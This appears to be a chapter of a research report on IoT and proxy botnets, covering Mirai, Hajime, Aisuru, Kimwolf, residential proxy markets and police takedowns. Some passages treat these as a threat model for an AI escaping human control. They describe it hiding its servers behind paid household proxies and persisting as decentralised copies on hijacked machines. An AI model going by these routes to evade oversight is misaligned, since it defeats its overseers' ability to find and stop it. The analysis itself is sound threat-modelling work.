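Laws can make future devices more secure by restricting what makers are allowed to sell. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to connected consumer products since April 29, 2024. It bans factory passwords that are the same on every device, and it requires makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. It sets no minimum for that period, so a maker can comply while promising updates for only a short time.

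The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on December 10, 2024, goes further. Under the timetable adopted then, from September 11, 2026, makers had to report flaws that attackers were actively using. The main requirements, including secure default settings and free security updates, normally for at least five years, apply from December 11, 2027.

Neither law requires makers to bring devices already in people's homes up to the new standard. A router bought in early 2027 and kept for fifteen years would be in use until 2042, so any effect on the number of open devices will take a long time to show in scans. A company that has closed can't supply updates, even if the law requires them.

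### How soon attacks begin

The first Heartbleed attack that Durumeric and colleagues recorded came 21 and a half hours after the announcement. They found no earlier attempts in stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server. With React2Shell, more than 180 addresses were attacking within 24 hours. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) found scanners spread across many networks, but the servers supporting the attacks were concentrated in a few places, which suggests a small number of organised, automated campaigns.

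Attackers now also move quickly on flaws in less famous software. OpenEMR is a free medical records program used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on November 8, 2026 and set up decoys in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were using five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 addresses.

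Published averages for the time from disclosure to attack vary so much that they can't all measure the same thing. ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation* gives about 8 hours for 2026, down from 53 days in 2024. A study of flaws from 2023, cited in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), found an average of five days. According to Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant's Data Proves It*, the 2026 report from Google's security company Mandiant puts the average at minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically started before a patch existed.

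A few extreme cases can also shift these averages a lot. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites a study of 75,807 flaws, of which 3,164 had public attack code. Half of that code appeared within two days of disclosure, but the average delay was 91 days.

Faster attacks make less difference than headlines suggest because owners are slow to fix known flaws. ThreatCluster cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. The share of organisations that had fixed all such flaws fell from 38% to 26%. If half the remaining vulnerable machines are fixed every 43 days, 92% are still open after five days and more than 99% after eight hours. An attacker who speeds up from five days to eight hours therefore gains only a few more machines, though these belong to the most careful owners.

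### Does AI help attackers or owners more?

AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 in the public CVE catalogue of flaws by November 13. Another counter had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searching. The pace rose sharply in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, had counted only 57,883 in the first eight months of the year.

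According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, and this share has stayed steady. Because the number of published flaws has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, to roughly 1,400 so far this year. Microsoft's count of exploited flaws, however, did not rise with its total. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws up to the end of November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025. Microsoft had marked 21 of them as exploited, compared with 23 the year before.

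Zero Day Clock advises against calculating a ratio of exploited to catalogued flaws. More organisations can now add flaws to the catalogue, which raises the total without making anyone less safe. Lists of exploited flaws record when someone noticed an attack, which may be long after it began. They also miss some attacks. For example, none of the OpenEMR flaws was on CISA's list when Baines wrote about them, although attackers had been using them for weeks.

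So far AI seems to have helped more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws by July 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Much of the attack code that AI produces is worthless. VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public samples and write-ups by mid-August, and Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, says that the most common reason for rejecting one was that it contained no attack code. But Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

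Flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic's Glasswing programme uses AI to find flaws and reports them to the software's maintainers. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered a critical review by VulnCheck of the programme's public ledger. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the rest may have been fixed without being recorded. Many maintainers are volunteers, and each report takes time to check even when it is correct.

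Whether owners gain from all this depends on how they look after their machines. If a company finds a flaw in its product before criminals do and sends out an automatic update, its customers are safer. But attackers can then locate the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. If a router stopped receiving updates in 2019, a newly published flaw in a component it shares with current models gives attackers another way in, and the owner gets no fix. AI could find and patch servers that their owners have forgotten, but only if someone gives it access and asks it to look.

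## How Mirai spread through cameras and routers

In its first months, Mirai got into devices by logging in with factory passwords, so it did not need a programming flaw. By September 2016 it was running on more than 200,000 security cameras, video recorders, home routers and similar devices. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed it from August 2016 to the end of February 2017 in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

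### The infection cycle

An infected device probed random IPv4 addresses for Telnet, an old remote-login service that many manufacturers left switched on. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a fixed list of 62. If one worked, it sent the address and the password to a report server and went on scanning. A separate program run by the operator, called a loader, then logged in to the new device, identified its processor type and installed a matching version of Mirai. The new device also began scanning while it waited for orders to attack a website.

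Older malware called BASHLITE had already spread by logging in with factory passwords, using a list of six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai had a longer list and a much faster scanner. Like the scanning tool ZMap, Mirai's scanner kept no record of the probes it had sent.

Trying only ten pairs made each visit quick but unreliable. If exactly one pair on the list worked on a device, and all pairs were equally likely to be tried, a visit would succeed about 16% of the time. Infected devices would then need about six visits to the same camera, on average, to get in.

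Once installed, Mirai shut down the login service it had come through and stopped any rival malware it found. Restarting the device removed Mirai but also turned the login service back on.

### How fast it grew

A quirk in Mirai's scanner made it easy to track. Every connection request contains a number that is normally random, but Mirai set it to the address it was probing. A network telescope of 4.7 million addresses received 116 billion probes with this mark. The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the number of devices ever infected at once, mainly because home connections keep changing address. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore counted only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour. To find out what the devices were and who controlled them, they added Censys scans, decoys that collected copies of the program, records of lookups of the control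 servers' names, and data from the targets of attacks.

| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2016, first minute | 834 |
| After 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

The paper gives an early doubling time of 75 minutes in the text and 76 in a chart. At 75 minutes, one device would double 16 times in 20 hours and become 65,536, almost exactly the number observed, but Mirai didn't start with one device. A single machine at an American hosting company had scanned the internet for about two hours that morning, and the botnet appeared about 40 minutes after the scan stopped.

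Between the first minute and the tenth, the number of infected devices doubled about every two and a half minutes. Cameras guessing passwords would spread the infection far more slowly, so the loader was probably working through a list of devices found by the first scan. From the tenth minute to the twentieth hour, the number doubled only about every eight hours. If it had doubled every 75 minutes from 11,000 at the tenth minute, it would have passed 600 million by the twentieth hour, which is more than the roughly 450 million addresses that the Carna botnet's scan had found definitely in use and reachable on the whole internet.

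A more realistic model takes account of the limited supply of open devices. *IoT Security* (2018) applies one to Mirai. In the simplest version of such a model, the number of new infections per second is:

μ × I × (N − I) / Ω

Each infected device sends μ probes per second to addresses drawn from Ω possibilities. N is the number of devices Mirai can infect and I is the number infected so far, which leaves N − I uninfected. At first almost all of them are uninfected, and growth is close to exponential. Once half are infected, half of the probes that reach a vulnerable device are wasted because it is already infected. Growth slows further as I approaches N. The version of this model in *IoT Security* also accounts for time lost guessing passwords on devices whose password isn't on Mirai's list.

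If N was 250,000, the middle of the September range, and the initial doubling time was 75 minutes, Mirai would have grown from 11,000 infections to 95% of the pool in about 11 hours. After 20 hours, it had infected only about a quarter of that number. Either it was spreading more slowly than the published doubling time suggests, or the pool was smaller in August than in September.

Both are likely. Most infected devices scanned at less than 250 bytes per second. A probe takes up at least 40 bytes, so these devices sent at most about six probes per second. With the 16% chance of getting in, the formula gives a doubling time of about three hours. This estimate is rough, because some devices were much faster and Mirai sometimes interrupted its scanning to guess passwords or attack. Slammer, a worm that infected servers in 2003, scanned about 6,000 times faster. Mirai's creators also expanded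 the pool before the end of September by adding passwords to the list, which let it into more kinds of device.

In September, Mirai ran short of new devices to infect. Infected devices were scanning the whole internet around the clock, but their number stayed between 200,000 and 300,000, so new infections did little more than replace devices that had restarted or gone offline.

### Which devices, and in which countries

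Antonakakis and colleagues found that Mirai had infected many routers as well as the cameras and video recorders described in early press reports. Among infected addresses that answered Censys scans over secure web connections, at least 37% were cameras or recorders and 6% were routers. Among those that answered over FTP, an old file-transfer service, about half were routers. The researchers could identify the device behind only 31.5% of all replies, partly because Mirai had switched off some services that would have revealed it, so the true mix is uncertain.

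Most of the devices that researchers could identify came from a few manufacturers, including Dahua, which makes cameras, and Huawei and ZTE, whose routers internet providers often supply to customers. One careless default setting in a popular model could therefore leave tens of thousands of devices open to infection.

Infections were also spread unevenly across countries. The table compares each country's share of infections on September 21, 2016 with its share of all devices that offered Telnet before Mirai appeared.

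| Country | Share of Mirai infections | Share of Telnet devices |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Colombia | 14.0% | 1.7% |
| Vietnam | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| China | 6.5% | 22.5% |

Mirai could infect a device only if it had an open login service and a password on Mirai's list. China would have had the most infections by a wide margin if an open login service had been enough. Whether a country's devices had listed passwords depended on which brands sold well there and what its internet providers installed. Telefónica's Colombian network alone held 11.9% of all infected devices, and ten networks held 44.3%. The United States had the most infections from several earlier worms, with between 26% and 44% of the total. Criminals considered machines in Mirai's main regions low-quality and useful for little besides proxies and denial-of-service attacks.

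### OVH, Krebs and Dyn

The devices' low quality mattered little for flooding websites with traffic. Attacks on the hosting company OVH began on September 18, 2016, and OVH measured a peak of one terabit per second from 145,000 devices, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. That is about 7 megabits per second per device, which many home connections can manage.

Three days later an attack on KrebsOnSecurity, a security journalist's website, reached 623 gigabits per second. The site had been attacked 269 times since July 2012, and this attack was 35 times the average size. Akamai stopped protecting the site, which then moved to a Google service that shields news websites.

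On October 21 a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that ran part of the system that converts website names into IP addresses. Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other sites became hard to reach, although nothing was wrong with their own servers. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was really trying to disrupt gaming services. Some of the Dyn servers under attack handled names for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet attacked Xbox and other game servers that day. About 71% of the addresses that attacked Dyn had also sent scans with Mirai's mark, so machines not infected with Mirai may have joined in. The Chinese company XiongMai confirmed that attackers had used some of its cameras, according to IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras*.

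### Copies fighting over the same devices

On September 30, 2016, someone using the name Anna-senpai published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum, which let anyone run a copy. The journalist Brian Krebs later identified Anna-senpai as Paras Jha, a student, who then pleaded guilty in a US court along with two other men.

Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure. Some groups probably belonged to the same people, since they attacked the same targets, but there were clearly several competing operators. Some operators removed rival malware from the devices they took over and also attacked each other's equipment. Of the 484 control servers in the study, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks.

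New features did not guarantee success. One group repeatedly changed its password list but ranked only 19th of the 33 by how often devices looked up its servers. The group behind the Dyn attack ranked first without any visible change to its program. Being early, or having a good loader, may have mattered more than clever programming.

Mirai variants continued to compete for devices for years. *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022) includes a study, first published with Christian Doerr in 2020, that used 7,500 decoys and recorded 300 million break-in attempts. It followed 39 variants competing for about 200,000 devices. A device often changed hands when it restarted, because restarting removed the current variant and reopened the login service to whichever one found it next. Some variants also took devices directly from others. Operators who knew which passwords a particular internet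 provider used had an advantage on its network until rivals copied their password lists.

Griffioen also found that Mirai was not self-sustaining. An infected device passed the infection on to fewer than one other, on average, before losing it. Mirai and its variants would have died out if the operators' own servers had not kept infecting devices directly. However, dozens of variants held most of the open devices, which left few free ones for each to infect. A worm with no competitors might keep spreading unaided.

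### A second pool of devices

Mirai jumped to 600,000 infections because a variant began exploiting a flaw in the service that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. Mirai had infected few of these routers with its password list before the variant appeared on November 26, 2016. Within two days, European networks such as Ireland's Eircom and Britain's TalkTalk were among the ten most infected, which until then had been mostly in South America and Asia.

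In Germany the variant knocked about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline while trying to infect them. The man responsible, Daniel Kaye, said at his trial that he had never meant to crash the routers. He wanted them for denial-of-service attacks, which crashed routers can't carry out. The crashes also alerted the provider at once, whereas customers might not have noticed a quieter infection for years.

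Deutsche Telekom automatically sent its routers corrected software soon after the attack. By December 10, the European networks had dropped out of the top ten again.

The original pool of infected devices also shrank. Between September 21 and the end of February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% in Telefónica's Colombian network, by 90% in the network of the Vietnamese provider VNPT, and by 80% in that of Claro, another large provider in Latin America. Such steep falls within single networks suggest that the providers intervened, perhaps by blocking Telnet, since customers acting separately were unlikely to have replaced or secured so many devices in five months. In total, infections fell by about 233,000 in the networks where they declined and rose by only 10,500 in others.

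Vulnerable devices were still available after these losses. Satori, a later Mirai variant, peaked at almost 700,000 devices, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025).

### Hajime and BrickerBot

Two other programs went after the same devices for a different stated reason, which was to keep botnets like Mirai out.

Hajime appeared at about the same time as Mirai and initially tried many of the same factory passwords. After getting into a device, it blocks the entry points that Mirai and similar worms use. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) found no sign that Hajime had ever attacked anyone. Hajime's anonymous author claims to be a "white hat" hacker who is securing the devices. But the author could send new instructions to almost every infected device within a day, so owners had to trust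 a stranger not to misuse them.

Hajime has no central server. Its copies find one another through the public directory that BitTorrent users use to share files, and they pass updates to each other. Because each copy creates its own cryptographic key, Herwig and colleagues could count copies instead of addresses. From January to March 2018, the number of copies at any one time held steady at about 40,000. But devices kept restarting and being reinfected, each time with a new key, so the researchers recorded 10.5 million keys over four months.

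In late March the worm's author added an exploit for a flaw in MikroTik routers. The average number of active copies rose from about 42,700 in the last hour of March 24 to 71,000 in the first hour of March 25. It reached 93,000 a day later and then stopped rising. Something similar happened in May with a flaw in another make of router, which researchers had published only ten days before. Each new exploit exposed a new group of devices, as it had for Mirai in November 2016, but this worm took only a day or two to infect the ones it could reach.

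*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) measured Hajime again between July 2022 and February 2023, along with Mozi, another descendant of Mirai. Hajime had received no update since 2018, and police had arrested Mozi's operators in 2021, but Hajime still held about 14,300 devices on a typical day and Mozi about 17,100. On average, Hajime lost only 11.5 devices a day and Mozi 1.3.

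Most of the apparent new infections were probably old devices restarting. Mozi can survive a restart on most of the devices it infects, but Böck and colleagues say that Hajime has to infect the device again. So at least one worm, Hajime, seems to have kept up a population for more than four years without anyone improving it, although Griffioen found that Mirai depended on its operators. This is one of the more worrying precedents for an AI population living on hijacked machines, though a capable AI model, unlike Hajime, is too large to fit on a cheap router.

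Hajime and Mozi also hardly competed. On any given day, fewer than 1% of their addresses overlapped, and in eight months Böck and colleagues saw only 611 cases in which one might have taken a device from the other. Hajime had 10 ways into a device and Mozi had 15, but they shared only four. Böck and colleagues suspect that the operators deliberately chose different flaws so that each would have some devices to itself. Early Mirai variants competed so much because they all guessed similar passwords.

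BrickerBot, which the security company Radware reported in April 2017, destroyed devices instead of occupying them. It logged in with factory passwords and overwrote the device's storage, often leaving it permanently useless. Its anonymous creator said the aim was to remove insecure devices before botnets could use them, and claimed to have removed more than ten million by the end of the year, which outsiders could not verify. Unlike Hajime's protection, which a restart undoes, wiping a camera permanently prevents botnets from using it. The owner then has to buy another one, which may have the same factory password.

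### Why the devices were so easy to occupy

The shared factory password was the main weakness. When a manufacturer sets the same password on every unit of a model, anyone who reads the manual or buys one camera learns the password for all of them. A list of 62 username and password pairs could therefore open hundreds of thousands of devices in dozens of countries.

The devices were also connected all the time. A laptop moves between networks and spends much of the day asleep, but a camera or router stays at the same place on the network, where it can be reached. Individual infections were still short. In the 2022–23 measurements, half of all infections ended within about 5.5 hours for Hajime and 7.3 hours for Mozi, usually, it seems, because the device restarted. But a restart doesn't change the password, so another worm can get in.

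Few of the cameras and recorders received updates. Most had nothing like Deutsche Telekom's automatic repair, and their makers were spread across many countries, so no single regulator or company could organise a fix.

Owners also had little way of noticing an infection, because a camera has no screen to show a warning and scanning at 250 bytes per second doesn't noticeably slow a household's internet connection. Antonakakis and colleagues suggested that manufacturers at least ask buyers to register an email address, so that owners would be easier to reach.

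A 2020 US law set security standards for connected devices that the federal government buys, but it doesn't cover the cameras in people's homes. Almost ten years after the release of Mirai's code, Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that attackers still widely exploit factory passwords.

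## Device botnets after Mirai: what they sell and what takedowns do

Mirai's operators used hijacked devices mainly to flood websites with traffic. The largest device botnets of 2025 could send about fifty times as much traffic, but their operators earned a steadier income by renting out the home internet connections of the devices they had hijacked.

### Aisuru's record attacks

The Chinese security company QiAnXin XLab first described Aisuru in August 2024. The program is based on Mirai's published code and infects mostly home routers, security cameras and video recorders that run outdated software or still have their factory settings. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* also lists several firewall models.

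In April 2025, Aisuru's operators allegedly broke into the update server of Totolink, a maker of cheap routers, and used it to spread Aisuru. XLab attributed this to unnamed sources, according to Krebs on Security (2025). If this is true, some owners may have infected their routers by updating them.

XLab's sources put the Aisuru botnet at about 300,000 devices in September 2025. A later Krebs on Security article (2025) reported that it had spread to at least 700,000 by late October, though that figure may include devices it had infected and then lost.

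The table shows how quickly the attacks grew. QiAnXin XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* gives the record at the start of 2025, and Particle News reports the November figure, which it attributes to Cloudflare.

| Date | Peak traffic (terabits per second) |
|---|---|
| September 2016, Mirai against KrebsOnSecurity | 0.6 |
| Start of 2025, record at the time | 3.1 |
| May 2025, Aisuru against KrebsOnSecurity | 6.3 |
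| Late September 2025, Aisuru | 22 |
| October 6, 2025, Aisuru | 29.6 |
| November 2025, Aisuru and Kimwolf | 31.4 |

The October 6 attack was probably a demonstration, because it lasted a few seconds and hit a server designed to measure attack traffic. If 300,000 devices had produced all the traffic, each would have sent about 99 megabits per second, compared with about 7 in Mirai's attack on OVH. The true figure per device is probably lower, because the owners seem to have used several botnets at once, but even 700,000 devices would have had to send about 42 megabits per second each. Faster home connections presumably explain much of the increase since Mirai.

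Floods this large also harm the networks they come from. Roland Dobbins of the network company Netscout wrote that outgoing floods of more than a terabit per second had disrupted broadband networks and made equipment fail. In an attack on October 8 against a company that protects Minecraft game servers, 11 of the 20 networks sending the most traffic belonged to US internet providers. Providers have more reason to clean up customers' infected cameras when the outgoing traffic slows other customers' connections.

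### Kimwolf and the way into home networks

In October 2025 Aisuru's operators used it to start Kimwolf, a version for Android devices. Most of the devices Kimwolf infects are TV boxes, small computers that plug into a television to stream films and sport. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* attributes both programs to one group, partly because they were signed with the same certificate.

Boxes infected by Kimwolf look up a domain name to find the server that sends them commands. XLab took over one of these names and counted the IP addresses that made contact. There were 1.36 million on December 3, 2025, 1.83 million the next day and 1.5 million the day after. On December 4, some of the botnet's other servers had been disabled, which sent more boxes to XLab's. Because XLab could see only part of the botnet, it concluded that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. This is plausible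 but uncertain, since XLab counted addresses, not devices.

Synthient, a start-up that tracks proxy networks, put the number at more than 2 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). US prosecutors put it at over a million, according to Alaska Native News.

Most of these boxes were behind a household router, which normally blocks connections from outside. Kimwolf's operators got past the router through residential proxies, which relay other people's traffic through a household's connection. Many TV boxes already contained proxy software. Normally, a paying customer of the proxy service specifies a website and the box connects to it, but some services also let customers specify a device inside the home. The operators could connect through one box to other Android devices on the same network, many of which had an open debugging service meant for developers. The operators relied on IPIDEA,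 a very large proxy service based in China, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026).

Mirai and Carna could infect only devices that answered strangers directly. Kimwolf's operators had found a second, larger supply, which internet-wide scans mostly miss.

### Boxes infected before sale

Some devices are already part of a botnet when the buyer opens the package. The largest known example is BADBOX 2.0, which consists mostly of cheap TV boxes. In June 2025 the FBI warned that it also included projectors, digital picture frames and car entertainment systems. In a lawsuit the next month, Google said the botnet had more than 10 million devices, all running versions of Android without Google's security protections. Jacobs reports in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* that it had grown from 74,000 devices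 in 2023.

Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes three ways the malware gets onto a device. It may be there before sale, it may arrive from the operators' server when the owner first switches the device on, or the owner may unknowingly install it with an app from an unofficial store. The operators used the devices mostly for advertising fraud, faking human views and clicks on adverts.

In November 2026 Google concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, had deliberately put malware on more than 1.3 million of them and sold access to criminals. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that researchers found the same malware, called XCPE, in karaoke machines and devices for remote medical care. Google tests Android devices before certifying them, but Videostrong's malware arrived only after the buyer first started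 the box. Google says it has closed that gap.

Patching can't help much here, because the company that would issue the patch installed the malware. Buyers also have a reason to ignore warnings, since many of these boxes offer hundreds of pirated television channels for a single payment.

### Renting out household addresses

Residential proxy companies need access to home internet connections. Most write a small piece of software that passes customers' traffic through the user's connection, and pay app developers to add it to their products. Many of these companies say they require the user's consent, but a botnet operator can install the same software on hijacked devices and collect the payment without asking the owners.

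XLab found that Kimwolf's operators had installed a program from a company called ByteConnect, whose website advertised $490 a month for an app with 10,000 users, 70% of whom agree to take part. At that rate, 1.8 million devices would earn $88,200 a month, or about five cents each. The operators don't need consent from the owners of hijacked TV boxes, so if every device took part, the monthly total would be $126,000, or seven cents each. These figures are estimates from an advertised rate, and ByteConnect was only one source of income. The operators also sold proxy access themselves, took payment for installing apps and rented out attacks.

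Customers pay by the amount of data they send. One seller of Kimwolf proxies advertised more than six million household IP addresses at 30 cents per gigabyte, according to TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics*.

Kimwolf used its devices mainly to relay traffic. In XLab's records, 96.5% of its commands were instructions to act as proxies, and the rest were orders to attack. The exact share depends on what counts as a command. XLab counted 1.7 billion attack commands in three days of November 2025, whereas the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* gives a total of just over 25,000. Presumably XLab counted every address attacked, while prosecutors counted every order.

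Some customers are ordinary businesses, such as those comparing prices in different countries. Others are thieves trying stolen passwords, and a growing number collect text and images for training AI models. Websites often block data-centre addresses, where most automated collection comes from, but they hesitate to block household ones. "It's really difficult to block, because there's a risk of blocking real people," said Riley Kilmer of Spur, a company that tracks proxies. Data collectors use household addresses particularly when a site requires a login or allows access only through its app.

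At least some of this traffic has gone through hijacked devices. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, found that the addresses of a proxy seller advertising to data-collection companies exactly matched ones he had already traced to Aisuru. He did not say which AI companies, if any, received the data. In October 2025 Reddit sued Oxylabs and other proxy providers, alleging that they had helped collect its users' posts on a huge scale. Oxylabs rejected the allegations and said no company should claim to own public data.

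The size of the whole market is uncertain. Spur told Krebs on Security that it had seen 250 million different residential proxy addresses in 90 days, but addresses change, so the number of homes must be much smaller. Two of the largest providers, Oxylabs and Bright Data, disputed Spur's estimates of their networks.

### Old routers as relays for spies

Government hackers also use household addresses, and they can operate with far fewer of them. KV-botnet consisted of thousands of routers and firewalls in homes and small offices. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, sent its traffic through them while breaking into US infrastructure. According to VPNCentral's *China-Linked JDY Botnet Expands to 1,500+ SOHO and IoT Devices*, the Justice Department said this concealed where the attacks came from.

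Researchers at the network company Lumen exposed KV-botnet in December 2023 and identified four clusters within it. The main cluster, KV, secretly transferred data, and another, JDY, scanned for targets. JDY now has more than 1,500 devices, mostly in the United States and Brazil, and starts looking for flaws within hours of their publication, according to The Next Web. Its operators may also be offering it to several hacking groups, according to The Hacker News (2026).

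A scanner spread over 1,500 routers with ordinary addresses is harder to block than one powerful machine. The operators don't need the routers for speed, since one computer running ZMap is fast enough.

Russia's military intelligence agency also had a network of hundreds of routers until the January 2024 action described in the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*. The department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes a much larger state-linked network, with more than 200,000 consumer devices.

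### Network position, not computation

All these operators sell or use the devices' home internet addresses and bandwidth, while processing power hardly matters. Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices, mostly TV boxes, seems to have been built only to relay traffic. According to Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026), its software registers a device, keeps an encrypted connection open and passes traffic through on request.

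Kimwolf is better evidence because its operators could run any command on the boxes, so they could have installed mining software. XLab found that they instead added two extra proxy programs to earn more from each connection. They apparently expected to earn more from a box's IP address than from its processor, which is not surprising for a cheap TV box.

Such a botnet would therefore be poorly suited to running an AI program outside human control, but the program could still use it to hide. A model running on a server elsewhere could send its traffic through TV boxes, which would make the server harder to find. It wouldn't have to hijack any devices, because anyone can pay to use their addresses. A gigabyte of traffic costs 30 cents and holds roughly a billion characters of plain text, enough for a great many messages.

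### What police seize and what they leave behind

On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices. US investigators seized domain names, virtual servers and other equipment that the operators used to send orders. According to Particle News, officials also reported searches in Canada and Germany and the seizure of storage devices and cryptocurrency.

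The infected devices stayed online in people's homes with the same old software and factory passwords, so other operators could take them over. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man from Oregon with running Rapper Bot, a botnet that competed with Aisuru, and investigators seized its control servers. Rivals quickly took over as many as 95,000 of its devices. Aisuru's operators took more than a quarter of them and went on to launch some of the largest attacks on record.

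A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000 devices, or 8% of the 300,000 that Aisuru had in September. The takedown helped Aisuru, but most of its growth must have come from elsewhere. The speed with which other operators took over the devices is more important. Dobbins said that even if owners restart and clean their devices, something else will generally infect them within minutes of their going back online.

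The March 2026 action did more lasting damage. *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that Bitsight, which had been tracking Aisuru since February, saw an average of 1,559 attack commands a day before the seizure. The commands stopped on March 19, and Bitsight saw no more until April 15. Some of that gap may be because Bitsight lost track of the botnet when the domain it was following was suspended. From April 15 until late June, it recorded an average of 521 commands a day, a third of the earlier level.

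After the takedown, the operators first tried to replace their lost control servers. Bitsight counted 123 new control-server addresses in the week of March 24, but when the botnet returned, it ran from about one server at a time. By the time Bitsight published its findings, it had stopped seeing attack commands. At the end of June, however, the operators had begun using Aisuru for proxies again, by having its devices search home networks for open Android devices and install proxy software on them. Bitsight had not seen Aisuru used for proxies in the previous four months and thinks the group had moved that business to Kimwolf.

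They also made their servers harder to cut off. In December 2025 unknown parties disabled Kimwolf's domain names at least three times. On December 12 its operators began storing the location of their server in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, a public database kept by many computers. No company can delete the record, and the operators can change it whenever they lose a server. Aisuru's new proxy software uses the same method.

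Arresting an operator doesn't necessarily stop a botnet either. On May 20, 2026, Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa whom US prosecutors accuse of building and running Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Bitsight saw Kimwolf scanning home networks by June 5 and trying to install proxy software on July 7, so someone else evidently still controlled it.

All these actions targeted the people and servers giving the orders. The Hajime botnet has lasted for years without a central server. Copies of an AI program that made their own decisions might not need one either, and the authorities would then have to clean the infected machines.

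### Closing the way in

Kimwolf broke into much smaller pieces partly because proxy companies closed its route into home networks, according to Krebs on Security (2026). After Synthient published its findings on January 2, 2026, dozens of these companies stopped customers from reaching other devices on a proxy's home network. This protected devices whose owners had done nothing, and it worked against every botnet using that route. But Krebs on Security also reports that resellers of other firms' proxies were slower to act, and that several new botnets copied Kimwolf's method and competed for the same devices.

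The proxy companies have been harder to remove. In January 2026 Google disrupted the proxy network IPIDEA. More than 550 hacking groups had used its addresses in a single week, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Customers moved to a competitor, NetNut, which belongs to the publicly traded Israeli company Alarum Technologies. On July 2 the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domain names and said NetNut was behind the Popa botnet. Alarum had earlier disputed that NetNut was a botnet.

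Google Threat Intelligence Group, in *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), estimates that NetNut lost millions of devices in the July action. It also found that when proxy companies lose devices, they buy capacity from competitors and resell it, which is how IPIDEA survived. Customers may notice little difference, because several brands can sell access to the same household's internet connection. In November Google seized the servers behind XCPE, which supplied devices to many proxy companies, and expected this to cut off more than 10 million devices in addition to the 1.3 million TV boxes. It is too early to know whether they will stay cut off.

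The KV cluster is the clearest case of a lasting takedown. It became largely defunct after researchers exposed it and the US government acted against it in early 2024, and Lumen still described it that way in June 2026. JDY, part of the same botnet, fell to about 650 devices in January 2024 but has since more than doubled. Their different uses may explain this. KV was a relay for spies, who need one that nobody recognises, so publishing its addresses can make it useless even if the routers are still infected. JDY is a scanner, which can keep working after people know about it as long as its operators keep finding new routers.

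## How cloud machines and forgotten servers are turned into miners

Operators of device botnets have little use for the processors in the cameras and TV boxes they take over, but intruders who get into servers often want the processing power, usually to mine cryptocurrency. Few rented servers have GPUs, so most of these intruders mine Monero, which can be mined well on ordinary processors.

### What owners leave open

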